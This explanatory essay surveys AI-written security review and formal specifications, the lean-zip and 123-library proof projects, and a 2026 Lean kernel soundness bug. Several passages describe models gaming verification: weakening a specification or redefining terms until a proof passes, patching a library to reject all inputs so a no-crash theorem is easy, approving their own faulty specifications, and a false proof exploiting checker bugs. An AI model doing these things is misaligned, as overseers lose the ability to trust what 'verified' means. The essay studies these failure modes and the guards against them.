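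None of these studies tested whether one model family catches security flaws written by another. They also didn't examine two different defenses, such as an encryption library and an access policy, that the same model had worked on. The quizzes and judging panels give good reason to expect shared security flaws, but the correlations of 0.21 and 0.391 shouldn't be used to estimate how common those flaws are.

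### What a second reviewer still adds

A second reviewer can be useful without being independent. The agents' programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment shared many failures, but voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed in a million inputs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often gain more from a check by another family than from checking their own work, although the gain shrinks as the two models' solutions become more alike. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking other families' work. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, accepts that models from one family may miss the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it, so it proposes leaving security approval to leading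 models that specialize in cybersecurity.

How much the second reviewer adds depends on how reliable the first one is. If two reviewers each miss a proportion *p* of flaws and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose for illustration that ρ is 0.391, as on Kohli's panel. If each reviewer misses half of all flaws, which is within the range these experiments found, both will miss about 35%. Independent reviewers would both miss 25%, so the overlap reduces the benefit of a second reviewer, but a second reviewer is still clearly worth having. If each reviewer misses only 1 flaw in 100, both will miss about 1 in 250, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. The second reviewer still catches more than half of the flaws the first one misses, but multiplying the two miss rates would understate the risk that both miss a flaw by a factor of about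 40.

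## Formal specifications written by AI models

A proof checker can catch a flaw that two reviewers both overlook, but only if the specification rules that flaw out.

Suppose that someone asks a model for a sorting program, and the model writes a specification with a single condition: the output must be in ascending order. Formally, *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. Adding conditions rules out more wrong programs:

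| Conditions in the specification | An output they allow for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, same values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, same items, each equally often | 1, 3, 3 and nothing else |

Only the last row describes what people mean by sorting. A verifier, such as Dafny or its counterpart for Rust, Verus, could not have pointed this out. It takes a program *f*, a precondition *P* that says which inputs are allowed, and a postcondition *Q* that says which outputs are acceptable, and tries to prove that

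*P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

In the first row, *Q* concerns only the output and doesn't relate it to the input. A correct sorting program passes with or without this missing condition, so its success doesn't reveal the omission. The program that returns an empty list also passes until someone adds the condition.

A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that wrong or useless programs also satisfy it. In the extreme case, the postcondition is always true or the precondition excludes every input. A postcondition can also be too strict, but someone will usually notice because a correct program then fails to verify. An overly strict precondition is harder to notice, because the proof doesn't cover the inputs that the precondition excludes.

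*VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) gives an example with both errors. A Java method swaps uppercase and lowercase letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The model's precondition excluded digits and exclamation marks, which the method handles correctly. Its postcondition required only that each lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a method that turned every "a" into "Q" would also have passed. It placed no requirement on what happened to uppercase letters. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepted the specification.

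### What "verified" covers

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that a single "verified" rate combines: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program's postcondition refers to the intended specification at all, and whether that specification captures what the user wanted. They call these failure surfaces.

A rerun of a 2025 pipeline used Claude Opus 4.7 to write programs in Dafny, which the pipeline then translated into Python. The model made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to anything defined in the specification. On two other sets of tasks, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of those accepted had such a postcondition.

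These figures are weak evidence of how well Claude writes specifications, because the pipeline hardly prompted it to write any. Nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. The example in the pipeline's prompt had none either, only a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Dafny still proves, for instance, that such a program terminates, but not that its answers are right. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to the separate specification. Some of those may be good, but a named condition that is always true would count as a reference. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results rather than the pipeline, and that seems right.

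Their own pipeline, which also runs on Claude Opus 4.7, rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. A poor specification is only one possible cause, since a program can also fail because it is too slow or was translated incorrectly. The second set gives stronger evidence that many specifications were wrong, even when the programs appeared correct. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed its hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a group of checks that included testing the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

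### How often specifications miss the intent

In *Verus-SpecGym* (May 2026), Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models can turn a description into a specification. They had models write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, based on the problem's English text. They then ran each specification on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case.

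| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | 22% |

The gap between the columns is the share of specifications whose only fault was being too weak, which is the dangerous kind of error. For GPT-5.3-Codex it was 19 percentage points. Some other failures are harmless in practice, such as the specifications from the three open models at the bottom that often didn't compile, since nobody could mistake those for a guarantee. Each model was limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

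Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, had GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and two DeepSeek models write specifications and proofs for Rust programs. They examined 7,081 results, all of which the Verus verifier had accepted. Only 42.3% passed all three of their checks: that the specification's conditions were not trivial, that they gave the right results on test cases, and that Verus could prove them equivalent to a reference specification.

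The remaining 57.7% were not all wrong. More than half of the flagged specifications were flagged only because Verus failed to prove them equivalent, and a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ. Failed tests are stronger evidence, and 23.6% failed at least one test case. Only 104, or 1.5%, were vacuous in the extreme sense. Most of the bad specifications were sensible but incomplete. For example, one specification for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection, so any list of that length would have satisfied it.

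Misu and colleagues found a similar gap in Java with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They renamed every method to "solve" so the models had to work out its purpose from the code. On 120 short methods, OpenJML accepted up to 67% of Claude's specifications. At most 50% also met a lenient standard for being meaningful, which was to accept at least half of the correct results and reject at least half of the altered ones. On a harder set of 662 methods, no model got above 11%.

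Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *AxDafny*. They translated 250 contest problems into Dafny with help from an unnamed model and reviewed the drafts by hand. A language model acting as judge flagged 14 specifications (5.6%) as not matching the problem, and the researchers revised all of them. One draft represented a set of chosen objects as a list but didn't forbid duplicates, an omission similar to the one in the sorting example. The 5.6% is not an error rate for AI-written specifications, since people had worked on these and the judge may have missed some mistakes.

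### Ways to test a specification

One way to find a missing condition in a specification is to change the program and check whether it still verifies. If someone replaces the body of a sorting program with "return an empty list" and it still verifies, the specification is too weak. Breen and colleagues substituted programs that return a constant or an empty result, and none verified in the 234 cases where the test applied. This rules out the most obvious kind of vacuous specification in those cases.

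Smaller changes to a program are harder to interpret. A sorting program that also swaps equal numbers still gives the right answer, so it should still verify. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) had to rely on this kind of test in 324 difficult cases. At least one changed program still verified in 61 of the 72 cases where the specification was tight, and none did in 21 of the 252 cases where it was loose.

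Their tool therefore looks for firmer evidence, which they call a certificate. A certificate of weakness consists of a second program that also meets the specification and an input on which the two programs give different answers. A certificate of strength is a proof that the specification allows only one output for each permitted input:

*P*(*x*) ∧ *Q*(*x*, *y*) ∧ *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ⇒ *y* = *y*′.

"In order" fails this test, because both an empty list and 1, 3, 3 satisfy it. The full sorting specification passes.

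Anyone can recheck a certificate with Dafny and a short validator, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. The tool produced certificates automatically for 3,570 of 3,910 Dafny methods. The researchers completed four more by hand and gave the other 336 to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, and the validator eventually accepted a certificate for every one. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed this division of labor for proofs, and the researchers applied it to a question about specifications.

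A strong specification can still be wrong. "Sort in descending order" also allows only one output, so it would receive a certificate of strength even if the user wanted ascending order. Silva and colleagues found one such case in a benchmark, where the specification allowed only one behavior, but not the one in the task description. Some tasks, such as finding any route between two towns, allow several answers, so a certificate of weakness for them is not a reason for concern.

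Examples can catch a specification that is precise but wrong, if somebody knows the right answers. To measure how much examples miss, Wang and colleagues took good specifications and made one condition stricter or looser. Their test cases caught 771 of the 943 changes. One change they missed removed the requirement that a number be greater than zero. Every invalid input in the test set also broke some other rule, so the specification still rejected them all. Among the accepted specifications that passed every available test, Verus could prove only 63% equivalent to the reference.

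The source of the examples also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that the competitors' hacks exposed errors the official tests missed. If a specification's author also chooses the test cases, any case the author forgot is likely to be missing from both.

Human reading is the only one of these methods that compares the specification with what people want without first turning their wishes into test cases, but it is fallible. In one of the benchmarks that Silva and colleagues examined, human annotators had approved 185 specifications as capturing their tasks, yet 19 of those also allowed a different behavior. A certificate of weakness can help a reader, because "may this program return an empty list?" is much easier to answer than "is this formula complete?"

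### Obvious properties and missing specifications

Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches formal methods, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) that models tend to write specifications that aren't worth proving. He examines a project whose specifications appear to come from an AI model. One of them, in a file that didn't run, defines a rule that a system may import data if the data is signed or the policy allows unsigned data. It then has the tool check that unsigned data cannot come in when the policy forbids it. This follows from the definition, so the check can reveal nothing about the system, except perhaps a typing error in the rule.

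Wayne calls such properties "obvious". They fail when someone forgets to update a variable or leaves out a condition. The valuable properties are "subtle" ones, which fail because two processes interfere with each other or because an early step causes trouble many steps later. He reports seeing the problem in almost every AI-written specification he reads, and he and a client could not get Claude to write a good subtle property even with explicit instructions.

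His evidence comes from one project and his own experience, and he admits it may soon be out of date. He also gives a counterexample in which an experienced specifier obtained a much richer property with a model's help, which suggests that part of the problem is users who don't know what to ask for. This does little to show that specifications can stay independent of the models that help write them, because a user who needs AI to write the specification may be least able to see what is missing.

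Chechik, Kang and colleagues' *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar, describes a small comparison of people and AI agents. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed asked both groups to design search-and-rescue drones and tracked how they turned loose requirements into formal ones. The agents produced well-formed documents but settled on details too early and lost track of context, whereas people kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable. The results are preliminary. Castillo-Effen concluded that agents should not handle specification without human oversight.

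A deeper objection is that a system may have no precise specification to write down. Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that only a few kinds of system have one that their designers and users agree on. These include compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and operating-system microkernels, which are the well-known successes of formal verification, but not web browsers or word processors.

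Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, which has a published standard and many working implementations. Users blame the program when a document won't open, so every PDF program repairs faulty files, each a little differently. Most of the files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. The resulting specification matched neither what existing programs do nor what Galois thought they should do. Clients had similar trouble with their own systems, and when asked whether some behavior should be allowed, they often said they had never thought about it. Galois argues that making proofs easier to produce won't solve this, because even Claude can't tell people what they should want a system to do.

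Cryptographic libraries and microkernels are on the favorable list, so a careful author has something definite to specify. Access policies, which Galois doesn't discuss, are probably more like the clients' systems. The organization should decide, for example, whether a contractor keeps access for a week after a project ends, but a model that fills in the answer makes that decision itself.

### Human error and signs of progress

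People made these mistakes long before models did. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers verified in Dafny. The program carried out each request exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but the specification didn't require this. Other researchers removed the protection against repeats with a small patch, and the broken program still passed verification. A later project found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

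Benchmarks contain the same kind of error. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, inspected a sample of translated specifications and found a handful with trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition when a model translated them, and others were already incomplete when a person wrote them. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications out of 762 and found likely defects in 36. In one case, eleven specifications by five models all required the smallest value of a list to be a member of that list. The reference had lost this requirement in translation from Dafny. After the researchers restored it, ten of the eleven specifications matched the corrected reference.

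Older automatic tools did worse than either. Houdini, which predates language models, fills in templates and deletes every condition that the verifier refutes. On the 120 Java methods, 87% of its specifications passed the verifier, but Misu and colleagues found only 2% meaningful. When the only aim is to pass the verifier, dropping conditions helps, whether a person, a template or a model writes them.

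A better aim should therefore produce better specifications, and two experiments support this. Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4o feedback on the wrong outputs that its specifications let through. Compared with the best prompts, this raised the share of meaningful specifications by 5% on the easier set and 12% on the harder one. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward for specifications that reject wrong outputs. On a benchmark unlike the training data, their 7-billion-parameter model's specifications verified about 50% more often than those of a model trained only to imitate examples, and scored 26% higher on rejecting wrong outputs.

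Newer general-purpose models probably write better specifications too. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger ones since the test on contest problems. But a stronger model won't remove a limit of the training method. Huang and colleagues obtained their wrong outputs by running the program and altering its results, so a model that learns from them becomes better at describing what a program does, including any bugs.

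### When one model writes both the specification and the code

Even if the same model writes both the program and the specification, a wrong program passes only if the specification allows that particular error. This can happen because the model misunderstood the task the same way both times, as with the closed accounts, or because the specification is so loose that it allows almost any mistake.

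A model that writes the program before the specification may derive the specification from the program, and so certify whatever the program does. If a proof fails, the model can repair the program, but it can also weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Breen and colleagues guard against this with a comparison that rejects any attempt in which an original condition is missing. The comparison follows fixed rules, so it works whichever model makes the attempt. A model can also keep a condition but redefine a term in it so that the condition is always true. To catch this, they rely on a second check by a language model.

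A model gets only limited protection from reviewing its own specifications. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its specifications that had compiled but failed their tests, and it approved 49 (26%).

None of these studies isolates the effect of having one model write both the specification and the code. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 for both, but didn't compare this with having another model write the specification. The closest evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.3-Codex in Python on 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. It solved 153 of them (82%), so most of its specification errors did not come from an inability to understand the problem, and they did not carry over into its code.

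On the other 34 problems it got both the specification and the program wrong. Those problems may have been harder, and nobody checked whether the faulty specification would have accepted the faulty program. To measure the effect of shared authorship, researchers could have two models each write specifications and programs for the same tasks, combine them in all four ways, and compare how often a wrong program verifies when both parts come from the same model and when they come from different models.

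## Software that AI proved correct: lean-zip and 123 open-source libraries

In two projects from 2026, AI models wrote proofs about working software and a fixed program checked them, much as Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. The smaller project produced lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Ten autonomous AI agents wrote the program and proved theorems about it. According to the Lean talk, the program also passed the test suite.

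### What lean-zip's theorem covers

The main theorem is that decompressing what lean-zip has compressed returns the original data. For any data *x* smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*x*, *l*)) = *x*.

By June 2026 the theorem no longer had a fixed size limit. The decompressor takes a maximum output size as a setting, and the theorem holds for all data within that maximum.

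On its own, this theorem is a vacuous specification. A compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. However, the agents also proved theorems about individual steps, such as the checksum, and a test suite should expose a program that compresses nothing. The main theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, but an attacker can send it any data.

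### Two flaws outside the proof

In April 2026 a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case knowing the code was verified made the agent give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs, and wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses of zlib. Standard tools checked for invalid memory accesses.

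They detected no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip. The agent did find two flaws elsewhere.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, because each array needs a 24-byte header. A 64-bit computer cannot represent 2⁶⁴ or anything larger in its ordinary arithmetic, so a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from zero. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the calculation becomes

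24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads the file into them as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1, overwriting the memory beyond them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the flaw, including versions older than today's coding agents, so a person almost certainly introduced it.

The other flaw was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of a ZIP file. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser requests that much memory without checking it against the actual file size. A tiny file whose header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashes the program, causing a denial of service. The ordinary unzip program checks the header first.

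Both attacks worked because lean-zip's parser, which nobody had proved correct, did not check the size claimed in the header. If the header claims several exabytes, the program runs out of memory. If it claims the largest number a header can hold, a sum overflows in the Lean runtime, which everybody trusted. Checking the size in the parser would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the overflow.

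Neither flaw refutes the proof. No theorem covers the archive parser, so its crash doesn't contradict anything the agents proved. The theorems describe Lean functions as mathematical objects, and they apply to the running program only if the runtime executes those functions correctly. The overflow shows that the runtime can fail to do so, but the theorem still follows from Lean's definitions.

| Part of lean-zip | Who wrote it | What supports it |
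|---|---|---|
| Compression code and proofs | AI agents | Lean's kernel checked the proofs |
| Theorem statements | Probably the same agents | Trusted |
| Lean's kernel | People | Trusted, though other kernels can recheck the proofs |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | People | Trusted; the overflow was in the runtime |
| C compiler, operating system, hardware | People | Trusted |
| Archive parser | AI agents | No theorem covers it |

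The theorem about compression holds whether or not the parser works, so the parser isn't part of the trusted base. A user who hears that lean-zip is "verified" could easily miss this.

An AI found both flaws, but nobody has to trust its judgment. Anyone can open the 156-byte file to see the program fail and run five lines of Lean to reproduce the overflow. Fuzzing complements proof even when it finds nothing. The developers of Keel, a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, fuzzed it with about 64 million altered inputs and saw no crash or memory error. *Keel* (2026) explains that fuzzing cannot add to a proof but tests the proof's assumptions, such as that compiled C code behaves as the developers' formal model of C predicts.

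### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The larger project also started from fuzzing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had Claude prove properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

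Nobody wrote new specifications for these libraries. Their developers had already written fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that take a string of bytes from the fuzzer and pass it to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behavior into crashes.
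2. A fixed procedure combines this program with formal models of RISC-V and of how Linux runs a process. It then generates the theorem to prove, which is essentially that the fuzz test always passes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The procedure then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

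The theorem covers every input *x* under 64 megabytes and every response *e* that the modeled operating system might give:

size(*x*) < 64 MB ⇒ run(*x*, *e*) ends normally.

A run ends normally if the program exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing can't establish that every input leads to a normal end. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs alone, forty times the number of runs in the lean-zip test.

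Some harnesses check for more than crashes. One kind compresses its input, decompresses the result and fails if the output differs from the original input. A proof that such a harness never fails therefore establishes much the same property as lean-zip's main theorem, for inputs under the size limit.

Claude proved theorems for 239 harnesses. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). People don't need to read these proofs, but they still have to trust several other parts.

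| Part of the 123-library project | Who wrote it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz harnesses | The libraries' developers | Trusted |
| Theorem statements | A fixed procedure generated them | Trusted |
| Models of RISC-V and Linux | Theorem | Trusted |
| Proofs | Claude | Rocq's kernel checked them |
| Patches | Claude | A new no-crash proof, logs and audits |
| Rocq's kernel, the compiler that builds it, operating system, hardware | People | Trusted |

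Lim and colleagues credit Theorem with the models of RISC-V and Linux but don't say whether people or an AI drafted them, or who reviewed them. All 239 theorems rely on these models, so an error in them could undermine many guarantees at once, even if Claude's proofs are all correct.

Such errors do occur. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify the compiled code of xv6, a small operating system. They found 11 bugs in xv6, one in Sail's model of RISC-V, which was part of their trusted base, and one in the tool that translates Sail models into Lean. A wrong model doesn't necessarily make a verified program unsafe, since the program may never use the instruction that the model describes incorrectly. But the proof checker cannot detect the error, because it checks the proof only against the model.

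The harnesses help with independence because Claude wrote neither the libraries nor the tests that became their specifications. If Claude misunderstood a library's purpose, that could make the proof harder to find but could not change the theorem.

### Bugs, patches and limits

The project uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so fuzzers are unlikely to find them. OpenNET reports a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, as well as logic errors.

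The patches need more scrutiny than the proofs, because proving that a library never crashes doesn't show that its patched behavior is right. For example, if a library crashes on certain damaged images, Claude could change it to reject every image, which would stop the crashes and make the theorem easy to prove. To discourage this, the project's scoring penalized patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, so that a reviewer can concentrate on those inputs. The team also logged and audited every patch.

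The guarantee covers only the harnesses, not everything else the libraries do. The model assumes a program with a single thread, a fixed memory budget and all its code in one file. OpenNET lists faults in multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and real hardware among the remaining risks. The 64-megabyte limit is easier to change, since the team can raise it, regenerate the theorem and prove it again. Claude could not prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the trusted components that were not yet public. It has invited others to check the work.

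Lim and colleagues add that proofs still require a lot of computing power, and that the project doesn't yet reuse proofs when several libraries depend on the same code.

Proving compiled code correct also removes the need to trust the compiler, but each proof applies only to one compiled program. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, so they run a different compiled version of the same source code, and their users must still trust a compiler.

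Others are working on that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof that covers a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program built with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The companies also combined AI models with guidance from human experts. Leip notes that x86 instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V ones, so the trusted instruction model may be harder to get right.

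### A bug next to a correct proof

Fuzz harnesses are convenient specifications, but their developers never meant them to be complete. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library they wrote as an example. Its three functions open a block of data, read from it and close it. The read function should copy no more than the remaining bytes, but it checks each request against the total size of the data instead.

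The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. On a first read, all the data remains, so the mistaken comparison gives the right answer, the harness never crashes, and the theorem is true for every input. But programs normally use such a library to read data in pieces. If a program opens 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read copies from position 40 to position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end.

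The example is artificial, and Lim and colleagues do not count how many of the 123 libraries have a bug of this kind. But the weakness extends beyond the example, because a typical fuzz harness makes one fixed sequence of calls, and a proof about the harness cannot cover calls the harness never makes.

They propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of instructions, so different inputs produce different sequences of calls. The harness must reject sequences that break the library's rules, such as reading from data the program has already closed. Otherwise the proof fails because of the caller's mistakes rather than the library's. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. These proofs are harder because they must cover sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

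The proposal would give up some independence in return for wider coverage. AI agents infer the rules from the library's code and documentation, state them in a formal logic and write the harness, and another language model helps to assess the result. If the agents mistake a bug in the code for a rule, the harness will block the calls that would expose it. Lim and colleagues checked their harnesses by hand for this reason, but the original fuzz harnesses did not need this check because their developers had written them.

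### Flaws in software that people verified

Even before AI wrote proofs, verified software had flaws in the parts its proofs did not cover. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that it translates programs correctly. In 2011, researchers tested it with random programs and found no bugs in its verified optimization steps, but they found some in its front end, which was outside the proof. The lean-zip test had the same outcome fifteen years later.

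Cryptographic libraries have had similar trouble. Much of the code in libcrux, a Rust library, is verified, but in 2025 it gave wrong results on ARM processors that lack certain instructions for computing SHA-3 hashes. The error was in the substitute code for those instructions. As with Lean's runtime, the verified code depended on this low-level code, but the proofs did not cover it.

Cryptographic systems also depend on the tools that connect their code to their proofs. Microsoft's engineers are rewriting SymCrypt, the company's core cryptographic library, in Rust. The Lean talk describes how a tool called Aeneas translates that code into Lean, so that the proofs apply to the code the engineers wrote. If Aeneas mistranslates something, the proofs apply to a slightly different program.

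A theorem that sounds simple can also depend on a long trusted base. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* reports proofs for 62 RISC-V instructions. The Ethereum Foundation lists what is assumed correct in those proofs, including the tools that translate the system's rules and the RISC-V specification into Lean, any processing after the translation, and the theorem statements.

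AI therefore produces proofs faster and in greater numbers, but the flaws occur in the same places as before. According to Lim and colleagues, seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, whereas Claude proved its 239 theorems in a few weeks. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while most of Claude's theorems show only that a program doesn't crash.

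Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that each proof now gets less scrutiny from experts. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, other experts reviewed the result, and some built further systems on it. Even then, CompCert and seL4 had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Reviewers clearly can't give every new theorem the attention that seL4's received.

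### Whether proof removes trust or moves it

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the optimistic view. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, he argues that who wrote a proof doesn't matter, because the checker verifies it. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one. He expects defining the specification to become the hard part.

Keles starts from the same facts but worries more about the remaining risks. A theorem covers every input, so one mistake in the trusted base can invalidate it. A bug report concerns only one failing input, which a person can confirm by trying it. Keles wants people to say which properties of which program have been proved, instead of calling software "formally verified".

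*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes another way trust can shift. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in the argument, but their examples are specific. In a common workflow, a model reads a program, writes a simplified description of it in a formal language, and proves theorems about the description. When researchers asked Claude to describe the etcd database's implementation of Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

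Neither project depends on a model's summary of the software, because lean-zip's Lean code is the program that runs and the 239 theorems concern compiled programs. Where a project needs a separate description, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the description and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Anthropic did something similar with another part of its work, an interpreter for a subset of Python with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases.

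Kleppmann is right about the author of a proof. None of the flaws in lean-zip or in Lim and colleagues' example involved a false proof, so better proofs from a more trustworthy author would not have prevented them. Keles, Tolmach and Klaus are right that somebody still has to choose what to prove and what to take for granted. Independence depends heavily on who makes that choice. The developers of the 123 libraries made most of it when they wrote their fuzz tests, before Claude was involved. In lean-zip the agents apparently made it themselves, and they left out the archive parser, which reads files from strangers.

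## The false Lean proof that two checkers accepted in July 2026

Both projects depend on a proof checker that rejects false proofs. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept a false proof. Such a bug would undo Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that it doesn't matter who wrote a proof, because a dishonest author could exploit it and an honest one would not.

Lean's developers guard against such bugs by encouraging people to use more than one checker. In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that a cheat would have to fool every independent checker at once. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this approach served the community well for many years and that very few bugs relevant to soundness turned up. But in July 2026, Lean's official kernel and its main external checker both accepted the same false proof.

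### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under repeated use of one rule. If the number is even, it is halved, and if it is odd, it is multiplied by three and one is added. The conjecture is nearly a century old, so a disproof would have been major news.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false proof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean detected no gaps in the proof, and its kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) says that Kumar was promoting his company, which uses a verified proof checker he co-wrote. Claude and anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick.

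Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False, a statement that can never hold. In Lean's logic, any statement follows from False, including the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after his report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of new types that refer to themselves inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. To check this definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a temporary type and checks that instead. Some container types take an argument that their contents never use. That argument does not appear in the temporary type, so the kernel never checked it and could miss an expression there that broke Lean's rules.

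Lean's front end, which turns source text into the form the kernel reads, does check that argument. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to bypass the front end. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file, and it can send definitions straight to the kernel.

nanoda did inspect the argument, so it should have rejected the proof. But it had a bug of its own, in how it handled projections. A projection takes one field out of a record, such as the first field of a record of type C, and the expression names the type it expects. nanoda didn't verify that name. The hidden argument applied a C projection to a value of an unrelated type, W, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains. (The Arena is a site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs.)

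| Checker | What it did with the hidden argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Did not inspect it | The temporary type left it out |
| lean4lean | Did not inspect it | This part is a port of the official kernel |
| nanoda, a week old | Inspected and accepted it | It did not verify the type name in a projection |
| nanoda, current | Inspected and rejected it | A fix for projections was already in place |

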